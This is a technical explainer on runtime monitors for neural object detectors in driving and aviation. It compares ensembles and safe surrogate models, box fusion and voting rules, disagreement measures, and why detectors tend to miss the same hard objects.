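# Ensembles and safe surrogate models as runtime monitors for neural object detectors

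## Object detectors, missed objects and runtime monitors

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image or a laser scan and returns a list of the objects in it. Automated cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, robots use them in search-and-rescue work, and engineers are developing them to find the runway for aircraft on approach. Some of the networks' errors leave no trace in the output, as when a detector omits a person standing in the road from its list. A runtime monitor runs alongside the detector and signals when the rest of the system should not rely on the detector's output.

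The primary detector is the network whose object list the system normally acts on. One way to monitor it is with an ensemble, in which several detectors, called members, process the same scene and disagreement among them serves as a warning. Another is with a safe surrogate, a second model that stands in for the primary detector on the safety-relevant part of its task. The surrogate may detect only whether anything solid lies ahead, or it may predict whether the primary detector has just failed. "Safe surrogate" is not a standardised term, and much of the research on such models uses the terms "safety monitoring" or "introspection". "Surrogate" also has unrelated meanings in security research, where it is a copy of a model that an attacker uses to rehearse an attack, and in engineering, where it is a fast approximation that replaces a slow simulation.

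### Boxes, classes and matching

Every entry in a detector's list has a bounding box around the object, a class label such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system drops entries whose score falls below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections. Thresholds vary widely. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, set theirs at 0.695 for a runway detector. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, counted every box scoring above 0.1 when they tested a LiDAR-based detector for cars. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser pulses and return a cloud of points.

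To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with reference boxes around the real objects. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so their IoU is 0.5, the usual minimum for a match. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 for their landing aircraft, which allows a sideways shift of about 18% of the width. Yatbaz and colleagues matched by distance instead, and accepted a box if its centre was within 3 metres of the object's centre on the ground plane.

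*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard rule for counting correct detections and errors. A box is a true positive if it has the right class and sufficiently overlaps a real object that no other box has already matched. Any other box is a false positive, called a ghost detection if there is no real object behind it. A real object that no box matches is a false negative, or missed object. Missed objects are not equally dangerous, because they include both a pedestrian with a badly placed box and a pedestrian with no box at all. A car may still brake for the first pedestrian, but its planning software has no detection of the second to act on.

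### Why a missed object is hard to catch

A monitor can check a ghost detection by looking at the box's score, size and position, and at whether it was there a moment ago. A missed object may give the monitor nothing to inspect, which is why Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) speak of "silent failures" in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*.

What remains in the output depends on where inside the network the object dropped out. The detectors that Miller and colleagues studied generate many candidate boxes, adjust and classify them, and then delete duplicates. They found five ways to lose an object in this sequence:

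- no candidate box covers the object;
- the adjustment step moves a good box off it;
- the classifier gives it the wrong class;
- the classifier scores every box on it as background;
- the last step deletes the correct box because it overlaps with a higher-scoring but badly placed one.

A detector can miss an object because no candidate box covers it, and the network's design affects how likely this is. For a 640-by-480 image, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 candidates, while RetinaNet uses 163,206 and so rarely lacks one that covers the object. If the detector assigns a person the wrong class or wrongly deletes a box as a duplicate, some box still remains near the person. If the classifier mistakes the person for background, the final list of detections may contain no box there, and a monitor that reads only that list has no score to check.

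Yatbaz and colleagues found that confidence scores can be a poor guide to missed objects. They ran the CenterPoint detector over 6,019 LiDAR frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In 918 frames (15%), it missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A simple monitor, whose alarm score rose as the highest confidence score in the frame fell, reached an AUROC of 0.436. AUROC is the probability that a random frame with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a random frame without one, so random guessing would reach 0.5. The monitor probably did poorly because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and among many objects one will usually score high. A monitor that used confidence box by box might do better, but it would still work only where the detector had produced a box.

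### Distribution shift and ordinary errors

Some misses happen because the scene differs from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, divide these shifts by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the content stays familiar, as with fog, dusk or a noisy sensor. In a semantic shift, familiar kinds of object appear in unfamiliar form, such as a truck lying on its side or, for a detector trained in summer, people in winter clothes. Ferreira and colleagues treat new classes separately. A network with no category for dogs, for example, cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road. Dario and colleagues instead count new classes as semantic shift.

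Detectors also fail on data that resemble their training data in every known respect. These failures, called in-distribution or generalisation errors, are common. Zimmermann and colleagues found that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, detected 64.3% of the people in test images from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs that also supplied its training images. COCO contains many small and half-hidden figures, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the detector would detect a pedestrian ten metres in front of a car, but unusual weather or strange objects are not needed to explain the misses.

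Conversely, many shifted images cause no errors. Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 2,212 runway images, and their detector still handled 71% of them correctly. A monitor that compared brightness, saturation and two other image statistics with the training data rejected 95% of the foggy images, although the detector had handled most of those correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

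The operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is specified to work, may differ from the conditions covered by the training data. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset lay within the range of positions and angles that Dario and colleagues had specified for the landing approach, and they discarded the rest before training.

### The parts of a monitored system

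Sensor data usually go to the primary detector and the monitor in parallel. The monitor produces its own result, which may be a second list of objects, a measurement of free space ahead, or a single number estimating the risk of failure. A comparator compares this result with the primary detector's list or a threshold and decides whether to raise an alarm. The system acts on the primary detector's list unless there is an alarm, in which case it takes a fallback action such as braking or handing control to a driver.

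Some surveys sort monitors by where they get their information. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, distinguish monitors of the network's inputs, its internal activations and its outputs. They consider only monitors that leave the network unchanged, which avoids retraining it and preserves any certification it has. Ferreira and colleagues add checks against other sensors, such as a LiDAR or a second camera. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, covers deep neural networks (DNNs) in cars and sorts monitors by working principle instead. A monitor can use confidence, estimate a drop in performance, look for inconsistencies between methods or sensors, or consult a record of past failures. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman object that an inconsistency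 check fails if all the methods fail together, which applies directly to ensembles.

None of the three surveys identifies a best method. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Ferreira and colleagues found the experimental results too contradictory, and the test methods too varied, to draw firm conclusions about which techniques work. Missed objects have also received little attention. Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate sixteen methods, six of which deal with object detection, and they list only one of these six as capturing missed objects.

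An ensemble follows the common arrangement but uses additional detectors as the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues repeat the traditional requirement that members be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Developers can make members differ by varying the architecture or the training data. They can combine the outputs by a vote or use the level of agreement as a measure of trust. Running several networks on every frame requires more computing power.

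A checkable surrogate is simple enough for engineers to analyse. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. This rule needs neither a neural network nor a description of what a human looks like. It is less suited to the road, where a car that stopped for every sensed object would hardly be usable. The car must stop for a pedestrian but need only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser reading alone does not distinguish the two.

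A learned surrogate is a model trained either to imitate the primary detector or to predict its failures. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone in them. On the COCO test images, YOLOv8's success rate on people was 64.3% overall and 84.5% among the images the surrogate accepted. The second figure excludes people in the rejected images, so the increase reflects better judgment of when to rely on the detector, not an improvement in the detector itself.

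Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which is already in use on public roads, relies on cameras alone and has a monitor that is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs them. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a filing by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports nine crashes in such conditions. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian, as NHTSA recorded when it opened the case in October 2024. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect the impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that an updated version of the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case, which covers an estimated 2.4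 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, which is a further stage of inquiry and not yet a finding of a defect.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error but makes the system useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed three measures to be read together. In its simplest form, each measure is a count of images divided by the total number tested.

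Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the primary detector misses a person in 100 of them. The monitor rejects 60 of these 100. It also rejects 45 of the 900 images the detector got right, and these 45 are false alarms.

| Measure | Images it counts | Share of all images | Share of the relevant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Wrong output, rejected | 60/1,000 = 0.060 | 60/100 = 60% (the monitor's recall) |
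| Residual hazard | Wrong output, accepted | 40/1,000 = 0.040 | 40/100 = 40% (false negative rate) |
| Availability cost | Correct output, rejected | 45/1,000 = 0.045 | 45/900 = 5% (false positive rate) |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.10, the hazard of the detector without a monitor. With the monitor, the system accepts 895 images, of which 40 are unsafe, so the unsafe share falls from 10% of all images to about 4.5% of accepted ones. At the same 60% and 5% rates, most alarms would be false if misses were much rarer. With only 10 misses in 10,000 images, the monitor would catch 6 misses and raise about 500 false alarms.

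A monitor can look better or worse depending on whether errors are counted as a share of all images or only of accepted ones. Dario and colleagues' runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of its test images. Three monitors in series cut the residual hazard, the share of all images that were accepted despite a detector error, roughly in half to 0.105, at an availability cost of 0.311. The system then accepted only 59% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on about 18% of those, which is close to its error rate without monitors.

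Counting images also treats every error as equally serious. In their general form, the three measures compare the expected consequences of acting with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues showed that the two versions can give very different results. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare and other disturbances affected the camera. The monitor checked the image contrast and looked for boxes that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Measured frame by frame, it did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents. Availability also fell by 80%, because in this set-up a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

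A false alarm can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rechecks each possible landing site at higher resolution, and if it rejects a good site, there may be no other. Its safety gain was 0.805 when each candidate site was judged separately, but 0.108 when judged on the site where the drone would have come down.

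## How an ensemble of detectors is built and its boxes are combined

An ensemble monitor needs at least two lists of boxes for the same scene and a procedure for deciding which boxes belong to the same object. Researchers developed most methods for obtaining and matching the boxes in order to make detectors more accurate, and usually report results as mean average precision (mAP). For one class, average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects it finds) as the score threshold varies. mAP is the mean over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1. An ensemble can raise mAP by missing fewer objects, but also by reporting fewer ghosts or placing its boxes better. A higher mAP is therefore only indirect evidence that the ensemble would catch objects that the primary detector misses.

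### Complete networks as members

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same architecture several times, each time with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order, which gives a deep ensemble. In *LiDAR-MIMO*, Pitropov, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained four copies of PointPillars, a fast LiDAR-based detector, on KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes from around Karlsruhe. Each copy alone reached an mAP of 0.62 to 0.63, and the four together reached 0.672. Compared with a single standard network, the ensemble produced only 3% more correct boxes but 32% fewer boxes on empty background, so the gain probably comes more from fewer false detections than from fewer missed objects.

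The standard network took 36 milliseconds per scan, including 16 to prepare the laser points. The ensemble prepares the points only once, but each member takes another 24 milliseconds, for a total of 112 if they run one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the delay but multiply the hardware needed.

Ensemble members can differ in more ways if their architectures differ. In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras combined networks of three types (Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD) on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The best single network had an mAP of 0.698, and the three best together reached 0.775. They also tried test-time augmentation, in which one network processes several altered copies of an image, such as mirrored or recoloured ones. This raised mAP by at most 0.055 over the same network without it, and they attribute the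 smaller gain to less variety among the predictions.

Adding a second architecture does not always help. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2021), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection*, combined two strong detectors, Hybrid Task Cascade and Grid R-CNN, and tested them on simulated video. Hybrid Task Cascade alone scored higher than the pair. A weaker detector can add more errors than it corrects, at least when the goal is a single merged list of detections.

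Members can also work on different data, such as images from a second camera, which may show a pedestrian whom a pillar hides from the first. An object visible to both cameras appears at different positions in the two images, so the comparator must convert the boxes to shared coordinates, such as positions on the road, before matching them. Each extra camera also adds the cost of a sensor and the computation of another network pass. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that extra sensors used purely for monitoring are not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

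### Cheaper approximations

Much of a detector's computation takes place in its backbone, the layers that turn an image into features. Many ensembles designed to use less computation share one backbone and duplicate only the heads, the final layers that turn features into classes and boxes.

*Real-time capable Ensemble Estimation for 2D Object Detection* (Enderich and Heming, 2022) builds an ensemble inside a single SSD detector. SSD starts from a fixed grid of candidate boxes, called anchors, and predicts class probabilities and a box correction for each one. Enderich and Heming gave it several classification heads but only one head for the box corrections. On KITTI camera images, three classification heads raised the mAP from 0.58 to 0.66, and five raised it to 0.71. Average precision for people rose from 0.29 to 0.42 with five heads. Running time grew by 18% with three heads and by 40%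 with five, whereas three separate networks would have added 200%.

Duplicating the heads was not enough to produce this gain. With N heads, where yₙ is the output of head n and ȳ is the average output, Enderich and Heming added this term to the training loss:

R = −(1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)²

Training minimises the loss, so the term rewards heads for differing from their average. A weight, λ, sets its strength. Without the term, a network with three heads reached 0.59, barely above the single-headed network. With the term, it reached 0.66 at λ = 0.01 and 0.64 at λ = 0.1.

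The system averages the heads' class probabilities at each anchor before it forms any boxes, so it doesn't need to match boxes between heads. The drawback for a monitor is that the heads use the same features and don't predict the box's position separately, although they can give different probabilities that an anchor contains a person.

Faster R-CNN can be divided differently because a separate proposal network produces its candidate boxes. In *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors*, Akola and Franchi (2023) compared three complete networks with three heads that shared one proposal network. Sharing cut the running time by more than a third and barely reduced accuracy. But if the shared proposals contain no box over a pedestrian, none of the three heads can detect that pedestrian. Complete networks each make their own proposals, so a miss by one network's proposals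 doesn't prevent the others from detecting the pedestrian.

A multi-input multi-output network trains several predictors, called heads, inside one network. During training, the network receives several different scenes at once, and each head learns to find the objects in its own scene. In operation, every input is a copy of the same scene, so the heads make separate predictions for it in one pass. Pitropov and colleagues built such a network from PointPillars, joining the inputs after the first layers to save time. Their network ran in 45 milliseconds but had the capacity for only two heads. *Robust Object Detection with Multi-input Multi-output Faster R-CNN* (Cygert and Czyzewski, 2021) reports that two inputs and outputs increased running time by 15.9% and the number of parameters by 0.5%.

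Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from relying too much on any of them. If dropout stays on after training, repeated passes over the same image give slightly different results, which serve as the outputs of the ensemble's members. The method uses little memory, but each pass takes time.

Dropout's effect on accuracy varies widely. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, ran SSD 20 times per image and raised its mAP from 0.530 to 0.566 with their preferred grouping method. Pitropov and colleagues used four passes and scored slightly below the single network. In Akola and Franchi's test on KITTI, dropout cut average precision from 0.440 to 0.216. The three experiments used different detectors and dropout settings,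 so they do not show why the results differ.

Qutub, Kose and colleagues (2022), in *BEA*, introduced the budding ensemble, in which a common backbone feeds duplicated detectors that learn together. Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Monitor*, applied the idea to DINO-DETR, a detector based on the transformer architecture that makes 900 predictions per image. They duplicated its final layers to create two heads, α and β. Prediction i from one head corresponds to prediction i from the other, which again avoids matching. For each box coordinate φ (the centre's two coordinates, the width and the height), the training loss contains one of two terms:

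- |φᵢᵅ − φᵢᵝ| if prediction i overlaps a real object;
- 1 / |φᵢᵅ − φᵢᵝ| if it does not.

The first term grows when the heads differ, and the second grows when they agree. Training therefore makes the heads agree on objects and disagree on background. Another term makes their class scores differ. Qutub and colleagues narrowed other layers to offset the parameters added by the duplicates, and the final model had 42 million parameters, compared with 48 million in the original.

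*Situation Monitor* reduces the differences between the two heads to one number for the whole image. This number is meant to flag unfamiliar scenes rather than a particular pedestrian the detector missed. The paper's supplement describes a version for single objects, which also uses the confidence score. That version had difficulty flagging vans and trucks as new when the training data contained neither, because they resemble cars. It also can't measure a difference for an object unless there is a box on it.

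All the figures in the following table come from KITTI, but the tasks and scoring rules differ, so only rows with the same detector are comparable. Running times are multiples of the single network's time.

| Members | Detector | mAP, single network → ensemble | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four complete networks | PointPillars | 0.624 → 0.672 | 3.1 | Pitropov and colleagues |
| Two complete networks | PointPillars | 0.624 → 0.654 | 1.8 | Pitropov and colleagues |
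| Two inputs and outputs in one network | PointPillars | 0.624 → 0.646 | 1.25 | Pitropov and colleagues |
| Four dropout passes | PointPillars | 0.624 → 0.617 | 2.8 | Pitropov and colleagues |
| Three complete networks | Faster R-CNN | 0.440 → 0.552 | 3.8 | Akola and Franchi |
| Three heads, shared proposals | Faster R-CNN | 0.440 → 0.547 | 2.4 | Akola and Franchi |
| Five classification heads | SSD | 0.58 → 0.71 | 1.4 | Enderich and Heming |
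| Two budding heads | DINO-DETR | 0.729 → 0.746 | not reported | Qutub and colleagues |

### Grouping and voting

Members that produce separate lists need a procedure for combining them. The one that Casado-García and Heras published works with any detectors, because it uses only their final boxes:

1. Pool the boxes from all members in one list.
2. Group boxes that have the same class and overlap with an IoU above 0.5.
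3. Count the boxes in each group and apply a voting rule to keep or discard it.
4. In each remaining group, delete duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and removes those that overlap it.

The affirmative rule keeps every group, even if only one member contributed to it. The consensus rule requires contributions from more than half of the members, which means at least two of three or three of four. The unanimous rule requires contributions from all of them. With two members, the consensus and unanimous rules are the same.

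The algorithm does not keep track of which member produced each box, so if one member places two boxes on the same pedestrian, both count as votes. A monitor should count distinct members instead, because a second box from the same member does not independently confirm the first.

Casado-García and Heras report full error counts for a network that finds stomata, the pores on plant leaves, in microscope images. The votes came from running this one network on altered copies of each image, a method called test-time augmentation.

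| Rule | Correct detections | False detections | Missed stomata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 16,600 | 2,341 | 1,239 |
| Affirmative | 17,003 | 3,600 | 836 |
| Consensus | 16,509 | 1,551 | 1,330 |
| Unanimous | 12,272 | 589 | 5,567 |

The affirmative rule removed about a third of the misses but increased false detections by about 54%. The consensus rule removed a third of the false detections but missed slightly more stomata than the network alone. Consensus gave the best overall balance for stomata because the network's main problem was false detections. On Pascal VOC, where the networks produced few false detections and often missed different objects, the affirmative rule did best. With all five networks, it reached an mAP of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for consensus and 0.51 for unanimity.

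A safety application may need to weight errors differently from either score. Where a missed pedestrian is much worse than unnecessary braking, the affirmative rule has an advantage that mAP does not capture. However, the rule keeps every member's ghost detections, so this drawback grows with the number of members.

### Weighted boxes fusion

Non-maximum suppression keeps one box from each group of overlapping boxes, even if all of them are slightly misplaced. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) averages them instead. The algorithm sorts the pooled boxes by score and goes through them in order. If a box overlaps an existing fused box by more than an IoU threshold (0.55 worked well), it joins that group and the algorithm recalculates the fused box. Otherwise, the box starts a new group.

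For a group of T boxes with scores Cᵢ, each coordinate X of the fused box is the average weighted by score:

X = Σᵢ CᵢXᵢ / Σᵢ Cᵢ

The fused score is the average score, reduced if some of the N members did not find the object:

C = (1/T) Σᵢ Cᵢ × min(T, N)/N

Suppose two members of a three-member ensemble detect the same pedestrian. The first box extends from 100 to 140 pixels horizontally and has a score of 0.9. The second extends from 110 to 150 and has a score of 0.6. If the boxes match vertically, their IoU is 30/50, or 0.6, so they form a group. The fused box extends from 104 to 144, closer to the first box because that box has the higher score. The average score is 0.75, which is multiplied by 2/3 to give 0.5 because only two of the three members detected the pedestrian.

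Solovyev and colleagues combined two related detectors with mAPs of 0.513 and 0.521 on COCO. Fusion gave an mAP of 0.534, and non-maximum suppression gave 0.527. Akola and Franchi found a larger difference with three complete networks on KITTI, where fusion reached 0.552 and suppression 0.487. On BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset, their ensemble with suppression was slightly less accurate than one network alone. The combining step takes about three times as long with fusion as with suppression. Fusion also works poorly when there are many low-scoring candidates. When Solovyev and colleagues used it in place of suppression inside a single detector, these candidates lowered the mAP from 0.490 to 0.453.

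Averaging fails when the members' predictions are incompatible. A LiDAR-based detector also predicts which way a car faces, and members sometimes differ by 180 degrees. The average would turn the car sideways, so Pitropov and colleagues took the direction from the most confident box. Lyu and colleagues took every property from the most confident box and found that this worked better than averaging. *Consensus Focus for Object Detection and Minority Classes* (2024) describes a voting system that weights each model by its confidence and lets the user protect rare classes from suppression. In tests on synthetic driving data, the system gave more accurate boxes than weighted boxes fusion.

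Fusion can hide the disagreement that a monitor needs. If only one of three members finds a pedestrian, with a score of 0.9, the formula reduces the score to 0.3. A system that ignores scores below 0.5 would then drop the pedestrian. A monitor should therefore compare the members' lists before fusion, or at least keep a record of the votes.

### How wrong grouping creates false disagreement

If the overlap threshold is too high, two boxes on the same pedestrian fall into separate groups. The comparator then treats each group as an object that only one member found, and raises an alarm even though both members detected the pedestrian. At a threshold of 0.5, two boxes of equal size are separated if one is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

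If the threshold is too loose, the comparator may match boxes that belong to different objects. Suppose two people overlap in the image, and the primary detector reports only the nearer one while a second detector reports only the one behind. The comparator may match the two boxes and find no disagreement, although each detector has missed a person.

Class labels cause a similar problem. If one member labels a figure on a bicycle "person" and another labels it "cyclist", a comparison that requires matching labels treats the boxes as unrelated, however well they overlap. Roboflow's *Detections Consensus*, a software tool for combining detectors, lets the user choose whether labels must match. Ignoring labels avoids false alarms from such mismatches, but the monitor may then take a box around a parked car as confirmation of a pedestrian standing in front of it.

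In a 2018 comparison, Miller and colleagues grouped the boxes from 20 dropout passes using four algorithms and several measures of similarity. The mAP varied by 5.3 percentage points between the variants, and some did worse than the detector without dropout. They also measured how well the resulting uncertainty separated correct from incorrect boxes, by averaging the share of correct boxes rejected and the share of incorrect boxes accepted. At the best rejection threshold, this error was 21.6% for the detector without dropout and 17.5% for the best variant, which grouped boxes only if they had the same label and an IoU of at least 0.95. The error does not count objects that received no box.

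A threshold of 0.95 probably suits dropout because all the passes use the same network and produce nearly identical boxes. Separately trained detectors differ more, so the methods for combining them use thresholds nearer 0.5. On images with familiar classes, Miller and colleagues got better results when each pass could contribute only one box to a group. This limit keeps two people detected in the same pass from being merged into one.

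Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran each detector 20 times and grouped the boxes by the distance between their centres, regardless of class or size. They note that not every pass finds every object. A group needs at least three nearby boxes, so an object found in only one or two passes, with no other boxes nearby, forms no group. This discards evidence that would be useful to a monitor, because the detector may well miss such an object in normal operation.

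### Measures of disagreement

After the boxes are grouped, a monitor can calculate how much the members agree about each object. Suppose M members process the scene and K of them contribute one box each to a group. Member k assigns probability pₖ(c) to class c, and p̄(c) is the average of pₖ(c) over the K boxes.

Class entropy measures how uncertain the averaged classification is:

H(p̄) = −Σ꜀ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c)

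It is 0 if the average assigns all probability to one class and reaches its maximum if all classes are equally likely. A high value can mean that the members contradict one another or that each is unsure.

Mutual information separates these cases by subtracting the members' own average entropy:

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

If one member gives "person" 0.9 and "cyclist" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each class and its entropy is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both members give each class 0.5, the entropy is again 1 bit but the mutual information is 0. High mutual information points to uncertainty about the model, which more training data could reduce. If entropy is high and mutual information is low, the image may be ambiguous, for instance because the figure is tiny or blurred.

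Box covariance measures disagreement about position and size. If bₖ is the list of member k's four box coordinates and b̄ is their average, then

S = (1/K) Σₖ (bₖ − b̄)(bₖ − b̄)ᵀ

The diagonal of this matrix contains the variance of each coordinate, and the sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the total variance. In the fusion example above, the left and right edges each have a variance of 25 square pixels, so the total is 50. A large total indicates that the object's position is uncertain or that the grouping has mixed two objects. The same shift in pixels matters less for a large box, so using one threshold for all objects would treat near and distant pedestrians differently.

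A box with small variance can still be wrong, because the ensemble members may all make the same error. Miller and colleagues found badly placed boxes with little variance. The measured variance may also be a poor estimate of the true error. Lyu and colleagues got better scores by setting the variance in proportion to the size of the box instead.

Some detectors also predict a variance for each coordinate, which represents noise in the data, as when only a few laser points return from a distant car. In an example from Pitropov and colleagues with two correctly detected cars, the predicted variance was clearly larger for the distant one, while mutual information was near zero for both. Roza, Henne and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection*, found that predicted variances were a better guide to detection quality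 than confidence scores. But using the variances to merge boxes brought no significant improvement.

The vote share is the simplest of the measures:

v = K/M

A low share means that most members have no matching box. Either the object is real and most members missed it, or the few boxes in the group are ghosts. For missed objects, the share is the most direct of the four measures, because the other three describe only the boxes that exist. If only one member finds an object, the mutual information and the box variance are both 0, which looks like perfect agreement even though every other member missed the object.

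### An example with five pedestrians

Suppose five pedestrians, A to E, are in front of a car that has an ensemble of three detectors. Detector 1 finds A, B and C. Detector 2 finds A, B and D, and also reports a false detection, G. Detector 3 finds A and C. All boxes are well placed, so the grouping makes no errors. A receives three votes, B and C two each, D and G one each, and E none.

| Rule | Votes needed | Reported | Pedestrians missed | Ghosts |
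|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1 | A, B, C, D, G | E | G |
| Consensus | 2 | A, B, C | D, E | none |
| Unanimous | 3 | A | B, C, D, E | none |

In this scene, the consensus list is identical to member 1's list, even though one of the other two detectors found a pedestrian whom member 1 missed.

If member 1 is the primary detector and members 2 and 3 are its monitor, the comparator raises an alarm when either monitoring member reports an object for which the primary detector has no matching box. Here it raises a correct alarm for D, a real pedestrian that the primary detector missed, and a false alarm for G. Counting votes cannot separate the two, since each has one box from member 2 and none from the others. Requiring members 2 and 3 to agree would remove both alarms.

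A different comparator might also raise an alarm when a monitoring member does not confirm one of the primary detector's boxes. It would then raise alarms for B, which member 3 missed, and C, which member 2 missed. Both alarms would be false because the primary detector detected these objects correctly. A monitor for missed objects should therefore treat an extra box in the monitor's list differently from a missing one.

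The result also depends on whether alarms are counted per object or per frame. Per object, the monitor catches one of the two misses and raises one false alarm. Per frame, it raises one alarm, which is correct because the primary detector missed D and E. That alarm would count as correct even if member 2 had reported the ghost but not D.

No member has a box for E, so E has no group, and the monitor cannot calculate an entropy, a variance or a vote share for it. In all three lists, the place where E stands looks the same as empty road. Lower score thresholds would help only if some member had a low-scoring candidate box there. A fourth detector would help only if it found E, and detectors often miss the same people.

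## Why detectors fail on the same objects

A pedestrian who is small, distant or half hidden is hard for all detectors to find, so a miss by one is evidence that the others have missed the same person. If three detectors each missed 5% of objects and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same object only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³ = 0.000125), or once in 8,000 objects. Real detectors' misses are not independent, so the actual rate is higher.

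### How varying difficulty produces shared errors

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural detectors existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how often such programs fail together. For each input, they defined the intensity of coincident errors, which later authors call difficulty, as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it.

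An object's difficulty d is the probability that a randomly chosen detector misses it. The detector is drawn from all those that a developer might produce by the same procedure, for example with different random starting weights. Shared training data also affect difficulty. If the data contain no wheelchair users, every detector trained on them is likely to have trouble with one.

For any single object, the model treats the members as separate random draws, so n of them all miss it with probability dⁿ. The overall probability is the mean of dⁿ over the objects that the system meets:

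P(all n miss) = E[dⁿ]

For two members, the definition of variance then gives:

P(both miss) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

The quick calculation gives the squared mean, which is too low by the variance unless every object is equally hard, in which case the variance is zero. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

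Suppose 95% of objects are easy and 5% are hard, and each detector misses 1% of the easy objects and 81% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05. But the fraction of objects that all three detectors miss is now 0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.81³ = 0.027, over 200 times the figure for independent detectors.

| | Independent detectors | 5% hard objects | 20% hard objects |
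|---|---|---|---|
| One detector misses | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| Two detectors both miss | 0.25% | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| All three miss | 0.0125% | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Majority vote of three misses | 0.7% | 4.6% | 18.1% |
| Primary detector's misses that at least one of two other members finds | 99.75% | 47% | 37% |

The last row matters most for a monitor. Hard objects are 5% of all objects but 81% of those the primary detector misses, so most of the objects that the other members need to catch are ones they are likely to miss too. Adding members reduces joint misses slowly, and the ensemble would need 29 members instead of three to bring them down to 0.0125%.

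A majority vote hardly helps here, because most members miss a hard object and outvote any member that finds it. Going from three members to five raises the vote's miss rate from 4.6% to 4.7%, and the rate approaches 5% as the ensemble grows. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the failure rate of a growing ensemble approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above one half. Depending on how the difficulties are spread, the rate may keep falling towards that limit, or it may rise towards it beyond a certain number of members. In one of their examples, an ensemble of seven did better than any larger one.

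The right-hand column shows a distribution shift in which hard objects become four times as common, while the detectors and the difficulty of each type of object stay the same. One detector now misses 17% of objects, and the majority vote misses more. The other two members can catch 37% of the primary detector's misses, down from 47%, so the monitor becomes less effective as misses become more common.

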